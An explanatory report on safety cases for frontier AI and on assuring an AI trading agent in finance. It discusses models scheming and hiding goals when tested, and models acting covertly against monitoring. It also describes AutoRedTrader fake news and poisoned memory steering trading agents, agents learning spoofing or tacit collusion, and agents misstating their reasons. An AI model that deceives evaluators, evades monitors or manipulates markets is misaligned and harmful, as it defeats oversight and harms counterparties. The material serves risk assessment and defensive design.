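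Deceptive alignment is even harder to address in a safety case. Feakins and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation company, in which deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But the developer would see a low score whether the training had worked or the model had become better at recognising tests and hiding its goals. The safety case needs another argument, perhaps from inspecting the model's internal activity, to distinguish between these possibilities.

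They also struggle to account for very large harms. They note that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite, and they suggest handling this with the ALARP principle (as low as reasonably practicable). But ALARP lets a company stop adding safety measures only when the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk. Someone has to put a finite value on the harm or set a probability below which the risk is tolerable, and there is no engineering formula for either.

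### The BIG argument

Habli, one of the critics, and other researchers at York have worked on a broader framework called BIG, for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and people's freedom to decide for themselves. An integrated case connects the technical claims to the setting where the system is used. For example, a safety case for an AI system that recommends sepsis treatment might include the clinical claim that the system won't needlessly suggest a drug to raise blood pressure when a patient's blood pressure is already high. That claim depends on how the developers penalised such advice in training. A grounded case ties evidence about the model to established practices such as hazard analysis.

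The argument has four parts:

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI ethics | Trade-offs between safety and other values, and whether the people affected accept them |
| AI system safety | Hazards in the wider system, and controls such as monitoring, backups and human oversight |
| Purpose-specific model | Training data, test data and safety requirements for a model built for one task |
| General-purpose model | Dangerous capabilities, guardrails, evaluations, audits and red teaming |

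Nearly everything in the case study by Feakins and colleagues belongs in the last row. They divide their argument by hazard and by stage of development, while Habli and colleagues divide theirs by how much of the world around the model each part covers. A developer could use both approaches, the first to show when it dealt with each hazard and the second to show where the harm could happen.

The difference affects how a developer would describe the weapons hazard. Habli and colleagues argue that a model can't cause this harm without a person who has hostile intentions and the resources to act on what the model provides. On this view, the model is a source of knowledge within a larger system, so the safety case should cover who can use the model and what else they would need. This is useful for a company that sells access to its model, because it can restrict that access, but less useful once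 anyone can download the model, since the developer then has little influence over the rest of the system.

### Would companies write good ones?

The field's newness explains why the early safety cases for frontier AI were incomplete, but a company can't offer it as evidence that a model is safe. Most of the papers date from 2024 or 2025, while nuclear engineers have been writing safety cases for about sixty years. Feakins and colleagues accept that the field is new and that its methods for evaluating models have "significant rigour". They want developers to keep these tests and put them inside a larger argument.

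The evidence for the engineering standard is also limited. Habli and colleagues acknowledge criticism, including from Leveson, that there is no robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works. Industries adopted safety cases largely because they seemed sensible. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review warned that safety cases could become paperwork that does little for safety. A developer who followed the engineering standard faithfully would therefore not necessarily have a safer model.

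In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts that companies will produce safety cases that provide high assurance, and thinks the format makes people's judgement worse. This is plausible, because an employee whose job is to argue that a model is safe has a reason to look for supporting evidence and to stop when there is enough. Greenblatt would rather companies collected evidence and reported how large the risk is.

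Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company has already decided and that engineers themselves have long criticised. In their view, a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what Greenblatt wants. They raise a similar objection to Dillon Bowen and colleagues (2025), who took British defence standards to mean that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling case. The Ministry of Defence in fact expects safety work to continue until a system leaves service.

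This is a good answer to the complaint about the format, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's prediction about companies. A company that won't write a convincing safety case at the end of development is unlikely to volunteer for the more expensive kind that starts at the beginning. The Nimrod review also shows that paper safety can occur even in a field with decades of practice.

A document called a risk report can have the same problem. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff's use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's objections would have been the same if the document had been called a safety case. The review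 helped because METR was outside the company and free to disagree.

### Agreeing that risk is low

METR reached a similarly split verdict on the August report's argument about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

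The reviewers did a fairly light review, working only from the internal version of the report. They were therefore better placed to judge Anthropic's argument than to assess everything Anthropic knew. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Readers can accept a report's conclusion while rejecting its argument if they have other reasons to believe the conclusion. Suppose METR was already 90% confident that the risk was low. If Anthropic's methods would produce a reassuring report 90% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, such a report should raise METR's confidence only to about 91%. If the methods would produce one only 10% of the time when the risk is high, METR's confidence should rise to about 99%. These invented numbers show why it matters whether a method would detect a high risk. Assurance is the part of a reader's confidence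 that comes from the argument and evidence, which in the first case is only about one percentage point.

METR's reasons for agreeing also determine how long its agreement will last. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR mostly accepted an inability argument and had doubts about control and trustworthiness. That argument doesn't carry over from July's models to a much more capable one, even if Anthropic trains and monitors the new model the same way. Anthropic warns that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models might already be better at acting covertly than it believes.

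METR made the same distinction in its review of the February report. It would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low if it had considered only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. A company could reasonably use the model on that basis, but it would be relying more on METR's tests than on Anthropic's case.

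In November, METR returned to the subject with far more access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement about assurance matters even if nothing has gone wrong yet, because a late warning leaves less time to prepare.

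Most readers can't settle this question for themselves because they can't see all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders who might have interpreted it differently never saw it.

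METR now shares the critics' doubts about assessing a model only at public release. In its June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for misalignment risk than assessments of a single model at public release. Anthropic's August report covers an internal model, known only as Model 2, that the company has no plans to release, so a safety case for public deployment would not have covered it.

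## What would safety assurance of an AI system in finance require?

A financial firm that builds a product on a frontier model still has to find its own hazards, set its own targets and collect its own evidence. Suppose a pension fund wants an AI agent to place its orders for shares. The fund's managers decide what to buy and sell, and the agent decides how to split a large order, when to send each piece, and which exchange to send it to. The fund and its agent are fictional and all their figures are illustrative, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on language models already place orders, some with real money.

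### Which losses count as harm?

People lose money in financial markets every day without anything having gone wrong, so the fund first has to say which losses count as harm. In *An Engineering View of Regulating AI in Canada’s Financial Institutions*, Rayside, Huang and Kapur (2020) rewrote US government guidance on self-driving cars for Canadian banks. Most of it still made sense after they replaced terms, for example "driver" with "operator" and "test-track" with "historical data". But they had no translation for "safety", "hazard" or "crash", and left those words to people who know finance better. They tentatively suggested that AI should not harm consumers financially, should not expose a bank to exaggerated risk, and should "preserve or enhance shareholder value". Enhancing shareholder value is an ordinary business aim, though, since shareholders who get no richer haven't been harmed.

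Five kinds of harm cover most of what can go wrong:

- Clients lose money through risks they didn't agree to take.
- Counterparties, the people and firms on the other side of trades, lose money through deception or distorted prices.
- The firm loses money it didn't choose to put at risk.
- The firm unfairly shuts people out of a loan, an account or their own money.
- Prices become unstable, or trading breaks down, for everyone.

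A software failure can cut people off from their money even when nobody has made a bad trade. *Software validation and artificial intelligence in finance* (Bakkar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), a Bank of England staff paper that gives its authors' own views, describes a case from June 2012. A UK bank reversed a software upgrade, but the old and new versions were incompatible, and about 6.5 million customers had trouble with their accounts. Some were abroad and couldn't get cash.

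For the pension fund, the hard part is separating harm from ordinary bad luck. If the managers tell the agent to sell £10 million of shares and the whole market falls 1% during the sale, the fund's members lose up to £100,000, but they accepted that risk by investing in shares. If the agent sells so fast that it pushes the price down 1%, they lose a similar amount, but this loss is a harm because a slower sale would have avoided it. The fund can estimate the second kind of loss by comparing the price it got with the price when the managers gave the instruction, and subtracting how far similar shares moved.

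### The agent's task and where it may work

The agent's task is to complete each instruction by the end of the day at the lowest cost. Bakkar and colleagues use almost the same task as an example of software that is hard to validate, because the timing, size and destination of the orders all affect one another. In conventional development, engineers break a high-level requirement into detailed ones and test the program against each. A neural network that learns the whole task from data has no such detailed requirements, so a tester can see that a sale cost too much but has no written steps to check for the fault.

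The fund therefore can't specify in full how the agent should trade, but it can specify where. Its operational design domain might require all of the following:

- The share belongs to one of 300 large companies on an approved list.
- The exchange is open and trading normally.
- Two independent price feeds agree to within 0.5%.
- The share's price has moved less than 5% in the past half hour.
- The instruction is for no more than £10 million, and no more than 5% of what people trade in that share on an average day.

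A simple program can check all of these conditions, whereas judging a patient's skin tone from a photograph requires image recognition, which may be wrong. Rayside and colleagues also want firms to describe the training data as part of the domain, and to review the domain on a schedule as the market changes.

The condition about price feeds works only if the two suppliers get their prices independently. If both take them from the same exchange and it sends a wrong price, the feeds will agree and the agent will keep trading.

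### From losses to safety requirements

With the losses and the domain written down, the fund can use STPA to work out which of the agent's actions could be unsafe. The main hazards are that the agent trades more than the managers authorised, acts on false or old information, trades faster than the market can absorb, or misleads other traders. Part of the analysis might look like this:

| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Safety requirement |
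|---|---|---|
| Sells more than the managers asked for | The agent loses track of its earlier orders | Orders for an instruction must never add up to more than the instruction |
| Buys a share because of false news | Someone plants a fake headline | The agent may trade only the shares named in a current instruction, and only in the stated direction |
| Sells far below the market price | A price feed freezes | No order may be more than 2% away from an independent price |
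| Keeps selling as buyers disappear | The agent is trying to finish by the end of the day | The agent may sell at most £500,000 in ten minutes, and must stop if the price falls 5% in half an hour |
| Places orders and cancels them to move the price | In training, this lowered costs | The agent may cancel at most one order in five |
| Leaves old orders open after a breakdown | The fund loses its connection to the broker | The broker must cancel all open orders after five seconds without contact |

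Fake news can change the trades an AI agent makes. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system called AutoRedTrader wrote fake financial news and refined it according to how a trading agent reacted. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. False information can also affect later trades. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, an agent stores a conclusion from an altered headline on the first day and buys shares because of it on the third and fifth.

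The requirement in the second row removes most of this hazard by narrowing the agent's job. A fake headline could still affect when the agent sells a share, but not which share it sells. An agent that chose the fund's investments would need much stronger protection.

The row about cancelled orders covers behaviour the fund might not notice because it would save money. If an agent places large sell orders and cancels them before anyone accepts, other traders may expect the price to fall and sell to the fund more cheaply. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2022), in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, warn that AI systems could manipulate markets in ways no human intended. A developer who looked only at the agent's costs would see an improvement, but the traders who sold to the fund would bear the loss. The limit of one in five is crude because honest traders cancel orders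 too, so someone would also have to look for suspicious patterns.

### A gate between the agent and the market

The fund can enforce most of these requirements with a small conventional program that sits between the agent and the broker. This "gate" reads instructions directly from the managers' system, has its own price feed, and passes on only the orders that meet every limit. Rayside and colleagues arrive at a similar idea from the guidance they adapted, a monitor that is separate from the AI and simpler than the AI.

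Jackson's formula helps to show what the gate relies on. For the first requirement in the table:

- R: the fund never sells more of a share than its managers authorised.
- S: the gate passes on an order only if that order, added to all those it has already passed on for the same instruction, is no larger than the instruction.
- W1: the broker accepts orders only from the gate.
- W2: the managers' system records their instructions correctly.
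- W3: the broker carries out each order no more than once.

The wording of S matters because sales take time to confirm. If the gate counted completed sales instead of orders, and the broker took two seconds to confirm each sale, an agent that sent 20 orders a second, each worth £10,000, could oversell by £400,000 before the count caught up. Counting orders avoids this, but an order that nobody accepts then uses up part of the allowance. The gate should restore that part only when the broker confirms it has cancelled the order.

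The gate also needs a safe response when it detects a problem. The driving guidance calls this a minimal risk condition, and for a car it might mean pulling over. For the fund, the gate could block new orders, cancel open ones and call a human trader. But stopping partway through a set of trades can lose money. If the managers want to sell £10 million of one share and buy £10 million of another, and the gate stops the agent after the sale, the fund is left holding cash. A 2% rise in the second share would then cost it £200,000. The fund could require the agent to alternate between selling and buying in slices of £500,000. A stop would then leave at most one slice unmatched, and the same rise would cost at most £10,000.

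Someone has to be ready to take over from the AI. Rayside and colleagues say a system should keep reducing the risks it can manage if no operator responds, so the fund might let an older rule-based program finish the purchase slowly. They also want records to show whether the AI or a person was in control before, during and after a failure.

One part of the driving guidance transfers badly to finance. Drivers sometimes break a traffic rule to avoid an accident, and under the guidance automated cars should be able to cope with such situations. Rewritten for banks, this seems to allow a trading system to break financial regulations in an emergency, which a regulator might not accept. Rayside and colleagues thought the adaptation worked "quite well" overall, but they say they have limited experience of finance, and they judged the guidance by reading it rather than trying it at a bank.

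### How dependable must the gate be?

Many trading firms already have order limits, in some cases because the law requires them. In 2012, when Bloomfield and Wetherilt compared finance with nuclear power, finance had no formal way to state how far anyone could rely on such controls. Both industries use automatic shutdowns. A reactor's protection system drops control rods into the core when a measurement crosses a threshold, and an exchange halts trading when prices move too far. The industries differed in how they decided what the shutdown had to do and how often it could fail.

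| | UK nuclear power | Financial markets in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing any member of the public, and lower if reasonably practicable | No numerical target |
| Failure of the shutdown when needed | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 for the main protection system | No stated figure |
| False shutdowns | A stated limit, such as one in 10 years | No stated figure |
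| Basis for the thresholds | Systematic analysis, often using 20 to 30 kinds of measurement | A few measurements, such as prices and numbers of messages |

Nuclear engineers summarise their analysis in a table that lists each fault, how often they expect it, and which systems protect against it. For a partial loss of coolant, which they might expect once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, the main system drops the control rods. If that fails, a second system of a different design injects boron to stop the reaction. A pension fund could draw up the same kind of table for stale prices and oversized orders.

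Suppose the agent sends 10,000 orders a year, of which 20 are hazardous, and the fund's trustees will tolerate one uncontrolled event a century. An uncontrolled event here means that a hazardous order gets past the gate. The gate's probability of failure on demand can then be at most

0.01 events a year ÷ 20 demands a year = 0.0005

or 5 in 10,000. This falls within safety integrity level 3, and by the 3/p rule the fund would need about 6,000 failure-free tests to support it. (Strictly, the gate acts too often for those bands, and the same target counted in dangerous failures per hour would fall in a lower one. The failure probability is a better guide than the label.)

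The gate, which checks share orders, would need to be roughly as reliable as a reactor's main protection system because the agent makes so many mistakes. Reactors rarely need their protection systems. Bloomfield and Wetherilt estimated that computer-based systems in France had responded to only about 500 shutdowns after many years of use. If better training cut the agent's hazardous orders from 20 a year to two, the gate could fail on 5 in 1,000 demands, and 600 tests would be enough.

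The fund could also add a second check, such as limits at the broker. Bloomfield and Wetherilt cite experiments in which adding a second, separately designed program made failures only 10 to 100 times rarer on average, because such programs tend to fail together. Even a tenfold reduction would be enough for two checks that each failed on 5 in 1,000 demands to meet the fund's target together.

A gate that blocked every order would pass all 6,000 tests, so the fund also needs a limit on false shutdowns. If the trustees allow two false shutdowns a year, the gate can wrongly stop at most about one in 5,000 sound orders. To support that figure, the fund would need about 15,000 sound orders without a false shutdown, or a year and a half of trading. The two limits conflict. Reducing the permitted price difference from 2% to 1% would catch more bad orders but also stop more sound ones on days when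 prices are moving quickly.

Assuring the gate should take much less work than assuring a reactor's protection system, because the gate might need only a few hundred lines of code, while a protection system may contain hundreds of thousands. Bloomfield and Wetherilt guessed that the analysis for a new reactor could take tens or even hundreds of person-years.

### Evidence for the safety case

At 20 hazardous orders a year, the fund would need 300 years to collect 6,000 real ones for the tests, so it has to generate them. A computer can do this quickly and check whether the gate blocked each order, but the tests will include only the hazards somebody thought of. Suppose one hazardous order in 20 is of a kind that no limit covers, such as an order of normal size sent in the few minutes of the day when hardly anyone is trading. The gate would then fail on at least one demand in 20, which is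 100 times the target, and the fund would have about one uncontrolled event a year despite a perfect record in testing. More work on the hazard analysis is likely to be more useful than another 6,000 tests.

The figure of 20 hazardous orders a year also needs evidence. Bakkar and colleagues suggest running a new AI system in parallel with the old one for a fairly long period, while the old one still makes the real decisions. If the agent proposed five hazardous orders in three months, the best estimate would be 20 a year, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 42. At that rate, a gate that only just met its target would let one through about every 48 years. To support the claim of no more than 20 a year, the fund would have to run the agent for a year and see no more than 12. The trial still wouldn't show how the market reacts to the agent's orders, because none of them would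 reach it. To find that out, the fund would have to start with small real orders and increase them gradually.

Tests on past market data have a different weakness, because a language model may have been trained on reports of what happened next. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which the risk-adjusted returns of such agents fell by 51% to 62% when the tests used data from after the models' training period. The gate contains no information about past news, which is a good reason to base as much of the safety case on it as possible.

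The main claim of the safety case could be that using the agent for the managers' instructions, within its domain, causes no more than one uncontrolled event a century and two false stops a year. The supporting claims might be:

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard record covers the significant ways an order could do harm | STPA, accidents at other firms, review by traders who didn't build the agent | Did anyone consider very quiet markets? |
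| The agent sends no more than 20 hazardous orders a year | A year of parallel running, then small real orders | Has the supplier changed the model since? |
| The gate misses no more than 5 in 10,000 of them | 6,000 generated tests, independent review of the code | Do the generated orders resemble real ones? |
| The gate stops no more than one sound order in 5,000 | 15,000 past orders | Do they include days of turmoil? |
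| No order can avoid the gate | The broker's settings, attempts to get round them | Could the agent find another password? |
| The fund can cope with a stop | Practice with human traders | What if a stop comes just before the exchange closes? |

Ren and colleagues warn that suppliers update the models they host, so a firm may no longer be running the version it validated. Bakkar and colleagues report that changes to computer systems were the largest source of technology incidents at UK financial firms in 2018. The fund should therefore treat a model update as a change to the agent and repeat at least part of the parallel trial.

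After release, the fund has to keep records that let someone else reconstruct each decision. The agent's explanation isn't sufficient, because it may misstate why the agent acted. In the hypothetical example from Ren and colleagues, the agent's records show 3,000 shares while the broker's statement shows 2,800. The fund could catch such an error by comparing the two daily. None of the studies Ren and colleagues surveyed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision, so this part of the safety case would be new work for most developers.

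### What a limit on one firm misses

The fund's agent may trade up to 5% of a share's normal daily volume. If 20 funds rent the same agent and the same news leads all of them to sell, they could together try to sell a full day's normal volume without any of them breaking its limit. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that markets can work well even when individual traders are foolish, provided that their mistakes are independent, but agents that run on the same model, or learned from similar data, may make the same mistakes. Ren and colleagues list as an open question how a supervisor could examine many agents at once without relying on what any one agent reports.

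Firms can also do harm together by trading too little. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025; latest version July 2025, then under revision for the *American Economic Review*) simulates a market in which two algorithms receive an asset's true value, which most other traders don't know. In each round, both algorithms choose one of 15 order sizes. A bigger order captures more of the available profit but moves the price towards the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for both. Two competitors therefore trade more than would maximise their combined profit. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) analyses a simpler market of the same type, in which a cartel would trade about a quarter less than two competitors and earn an eighth more.

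The algorithms use Q-learning, which keeps a score for each order size in each situation and updates it after every round. They mostly choose the size with the highest score, and try others at random less and less often. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each market, and continued each session until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million rounds. They measured collusion by

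Δ = (π − πₙ) ÷ (πₘ − πₙ)

where π is the algorithms' average profit, πₙ is what they would earn by competing, and πₘ is what a perfect cartel would earn. Competition gives 0 and a cartel gives 1. Across a wide range of markets, the algorithms earned more than competitors would, though nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they couldn't communicate.

This happened in two ways. Where prices revealed a lot about how aggressively the other algorithm was trading, both traded cautiously as long as prices moved moderately, and aggressively after a large move. An algorithm that tried to take more than its share would set off a period of fierce competition and end up worse off.

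Where random trading made prices noisier, a flaw in the learning led both algorithms to avoid large orders that would have been profitable. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". When a large order made a big loss through bad luck, the algorithm gave that size a low score and rarely used it again, so the score stayed too low. Scores that were too high because of good luck came down, because the algorithm kept using those sizes.

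In both cases, trading became more expensive for everyone else and prices became less accurate. A pension fund in such a market would get worse prices for its members. Its own gate wouldn't help, since the orders would be close to the market price. Limiting the size of the algorithms' orders wouldn't help either, because the harm comes from orders being smaller than they would be under competition.

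The financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, so it can't occur without agreement or intent. He may be right about the word, and the definition could matter in court. It doesn't matter much to a hazard analysis, which examines who loses and why.

Tran and Yu ask a more important question, whether the algorithms punish each other for competing. They copied a simulated market, forced one trader in the copy to trade harder for one round, and compared the two versions. Their Q-learning traders had gone 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, yet the rival didn't react and the trader that traded harder made money. Correcting the flaw in the learning removed the effect, which suggests a technical remedy, at least in noisy markets. Their result doesn't rule out the other mechanism, because Dou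 and colleagues found it only in markets with many investors who ignore news about an asset's value, and Tran and Yu's market has no such investors.

None of this shows that real trading firms' algorithms collude. The simulated traders knew the asset's value exactly and took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to converge. Language models may also behave differently. When Tran and Yu put GPT-5.5 in their market without further training, it traded at almost exactly the competitive level. But the simulations show that algorithms can harm a market even if each would pass a safety assessment on its own.

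Bloomfield and Wetherilt suggested that a market should be able to withstand one rogue algorithm, and that a separate safeguard should protect it from many algorithms acting together. They said this safeguard had not yet been designed. An exchange or regulator is better placed to provide it than a pension fund, which can't see what other firms are doing. The fund can at least find out how many others use the same agent.

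### Do nuclear methods suit finance?

Taking risks is part of the purpose of finance, but not of running a reactor. This is less of a problem for the pension fund, because the managers choose the risks and the agent only carries out their decisions. Assurance would be harder if the agent chose the investments. If a share it bought lost half its value, the cause might be a fake headline or bad luck, and the firm couldn't tell which from the loss alone. The firm would therefore need limits on things it can check beforehand, such as how much of the fund is in one company. Incentives also differ, because a trading firm may earn more by running close to its limits, so the people who set them shouldn't be paid according to the agent's profits.

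Markets also adapt to controls, unlike the physics of a reactor. Bloomfield and Wetherilt mention a concern that traders who expect a trading halt may rush to sell before it starts, which makes the halt more likely. They found the evidence on whether halts calm prices largely inconclusive. The fund's gate has a similar weakness. If rivals learned that it stops the fund from selling after a 5% fall in half an hour, one of them might push the price down to trigger it. This objection is strong against limits based on prices, which depend on how other people behave, but weak against a rule that the fund must never sell more than its managers asked for, which holds whatever the market does.

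The most difficult objection is that nobody has agreed how much financial risk is tolerable. The target of one event a century is invented, and it determines the number of tests. A target that suits one fund may also be too weak for the whole market. If 1,000 funds used similar agents and each met the target, there would be about 10 uncontrolled events a year. Nuclear regulators handle this by setting separate targets for the risk to an individual and the risk of an accident that kills 100 people or more. Those targets took decades of argument to set, including a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s.

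Finance can't copy those figures and has no agreed number of its own, but a firm should still state one. A firm that connects an agent to the market has accepted some rate of failure, even if nobody has written it down. If the trustees state a target of one event a century, the fund's members can ask how much an event would cost them and whether the target is strict enough. A precise figure may look better founded than it is, so the safety case should include an explanation of where it came from.

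### When the harm is slow

A model that decides who gets a loan needs the same kind of analysis, but few of the pension fund's protections would work for it. The harm falls mainly on applicants, and no single decision looks like an emergency. If the model wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant, the bank may never find out, because it can't observe whether someone would have repaid a loan they didn't get. Its records of past loans also lack this information for applicants it refused.

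Bakkar and colleagues explain that a bank would normally test credit-scoring software by checking whether it collects the right details, calculates a sensible probability of default, and puts extreme cases at the right end of the scale. A model can pass all these tests and still treat one group of people worse than another. The safety requirement therefore has to cover error rates over many decisions. For example, it could require that the model not refuse applicants who would repay much more often in one group than in another. Telling a 10% error rate from a 15% one takes roughly 700 such applicants in each group, and the bank would have to lend to some people the model would refuse to learn which of them would repay.

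Rayside and colleagues want firms to show that they haven't trained a system on protected characteristics such as race. This isn't enough, because a postcode can carry much of the same information. A bank that holds no data on race also can't compare its error rates between racial groups.

A lending model has no equivalent of cancelling open orders, either. Refusing everyone would harm creditworthy applicants, and approving everyone would harm the bank and the people who couldn't repay. If the bank finds a problem, it could return to its previous model while staff review doubtful cases, but it would also have to find the people it has already refused and reconsider their applications.

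## How much of this do financial rules already require?

Financial regulators already require some of the protections in the pension fund's design, mainly limits on orders and a way to cancel them. They also expect large banks to check their models. But few of their rules require firms to start by identifying who could get hurt, and none of the main ones sets a numerical limit on how often a protection may fail.

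### What validators check

The main US text on models in banking is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other regulators in April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the standard since 2011, and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A typical example is a program that predicts how many borrowers will default.

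Validators evaluate whether a model performs as expected. Their work has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** they examine the model's design, assumptions and data.
- **Outcomes analysis:** they compare its outputs with what actually happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** they check that it still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough in the bank to get things changed. This is similar to the independent review that Britain's nuclear regulator wants for software.

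Validation starts from the model's errors, while hazard analysis starts from the loss to be prevented. Suppose a bank's model forecasts how far its own sales will push down a share price, and the bank accepts an average error of up to 0.1 percentage points. On 247 trading days out of 250, the error is 0.05 points. On the other three, when buyers disappear, it is 3 points. The average error is about 0.085 points, so the model passes. A validator who looked at outliers, which the guidance mentions as an option, would notice the three bad days and might recalibrate the model. A hazard analyst would ask what should stop the sale on such a day, even if nobody can improve the forecast.

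SR 26-2 warns that a sound model can still carry high risk if someone misapplies it, even when its outputs are accurate and match its design objective. It also warns that several models can go wrong together if they share data or assumptions. Both points would fit easily into a hazard analysis.

The new guidance takes a narrower view of harm than the old one. SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused outputs, while SR 26-2 refers to "adverse financial consequences". Its examples are financial loss, errors in financial statements and bad management decisions, which mostly affect the bank. Harm to a wrongly refused applicant isn't among them. (US law separately forbids discrimination in lending, but a model can wrongly refuse people without discriminating.)

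Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

### Outside the guidance

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank built something like the pension fund's agent and gate, neither would count as a model, because the agent would be too new and the gate too simple. Excluding simple programs is reasonable in guidance about estimates, but most of the safety evidence in this design concerns the gate.

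The footnote that makes the exclusion also tells banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". By early December, more than seven months later, there was no public sign of it.

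The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly and was slowing careful projects. It objects that the regulators removed the old framework for these systems without replacing it, and predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI agents. Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve have already been questioning banks about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations.

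In November, the OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners to use on those questions. The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what the law had called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary bank software as well as more advanced systems. The framework (OCC, 2026) ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure or misuse. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. A safety engineer would agree, because the hazard depends on what the system can do to the world.

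Other parts of the framework also resemble the assurance steps. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists these among the things a bank may do:

- write down what a system is for, what it is not for, what it may access and when to suspend it
- monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance
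- test how it would contain a failure, keep working and recover

The framework also distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who watches and can step in, whereas "human in the loop" is often used for both. But it sets no expectations for banks and uses the word "may" throughout. It describes assurance as evidence that controls continue to operate effectively. Knight Capital's staff had gathered such evidence the year before the firm's trading accident, but they had not asked which hazards the controls failed to cover.

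Britain didn't exclude generative AI in the same way. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks there, has applied its model risk principles, SS1/23, since May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model. The PRA also wants banks to consider applying the principles to complex rule-based programs that matter to their decisions. A bank's board has to decide how much model risk the bank will accept, and validators have to be independent of developers. Like the US guidance, though, SS1/23 starts from the model and doesn't call on banks to look for everyone the model could harm.

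### Order limits as safety functions

Trading rules come closer to safety engineering because they put a barrier between a program and the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, in 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic controls that:

- stop orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit
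- reject orders whose price or size is out of range, and orders that look like duplicates
- block trading by people who aren't authorised

With some exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight, so the law already required such controls at the time of Knight's accident.

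The EU's equivalent, a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6, covers more of a system's life. Investment firms that trade by algorithm must test a system away from live trading before they use it, then release it with limits on how much it can trade and where. They must set price limits, maximum order sizes and a cap on the number of messages. Staff must watch trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also be able to cancel all its open orders immediately, which the US rule doesn't mention. Once a year, its risk managers must write a validation report for senior managers to approve.

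In Jackson's terms, RTS 6 combines intent-matching with safety. One aim of testing is to ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". Another is to ensure that it doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and still works when markets are under stress. The selling program in the Flash Crash would probably have passed a test of the first aim but might have failed a test of the second. A firm could learn something from testing both, though no test can fully reproduce a real market's reaction.

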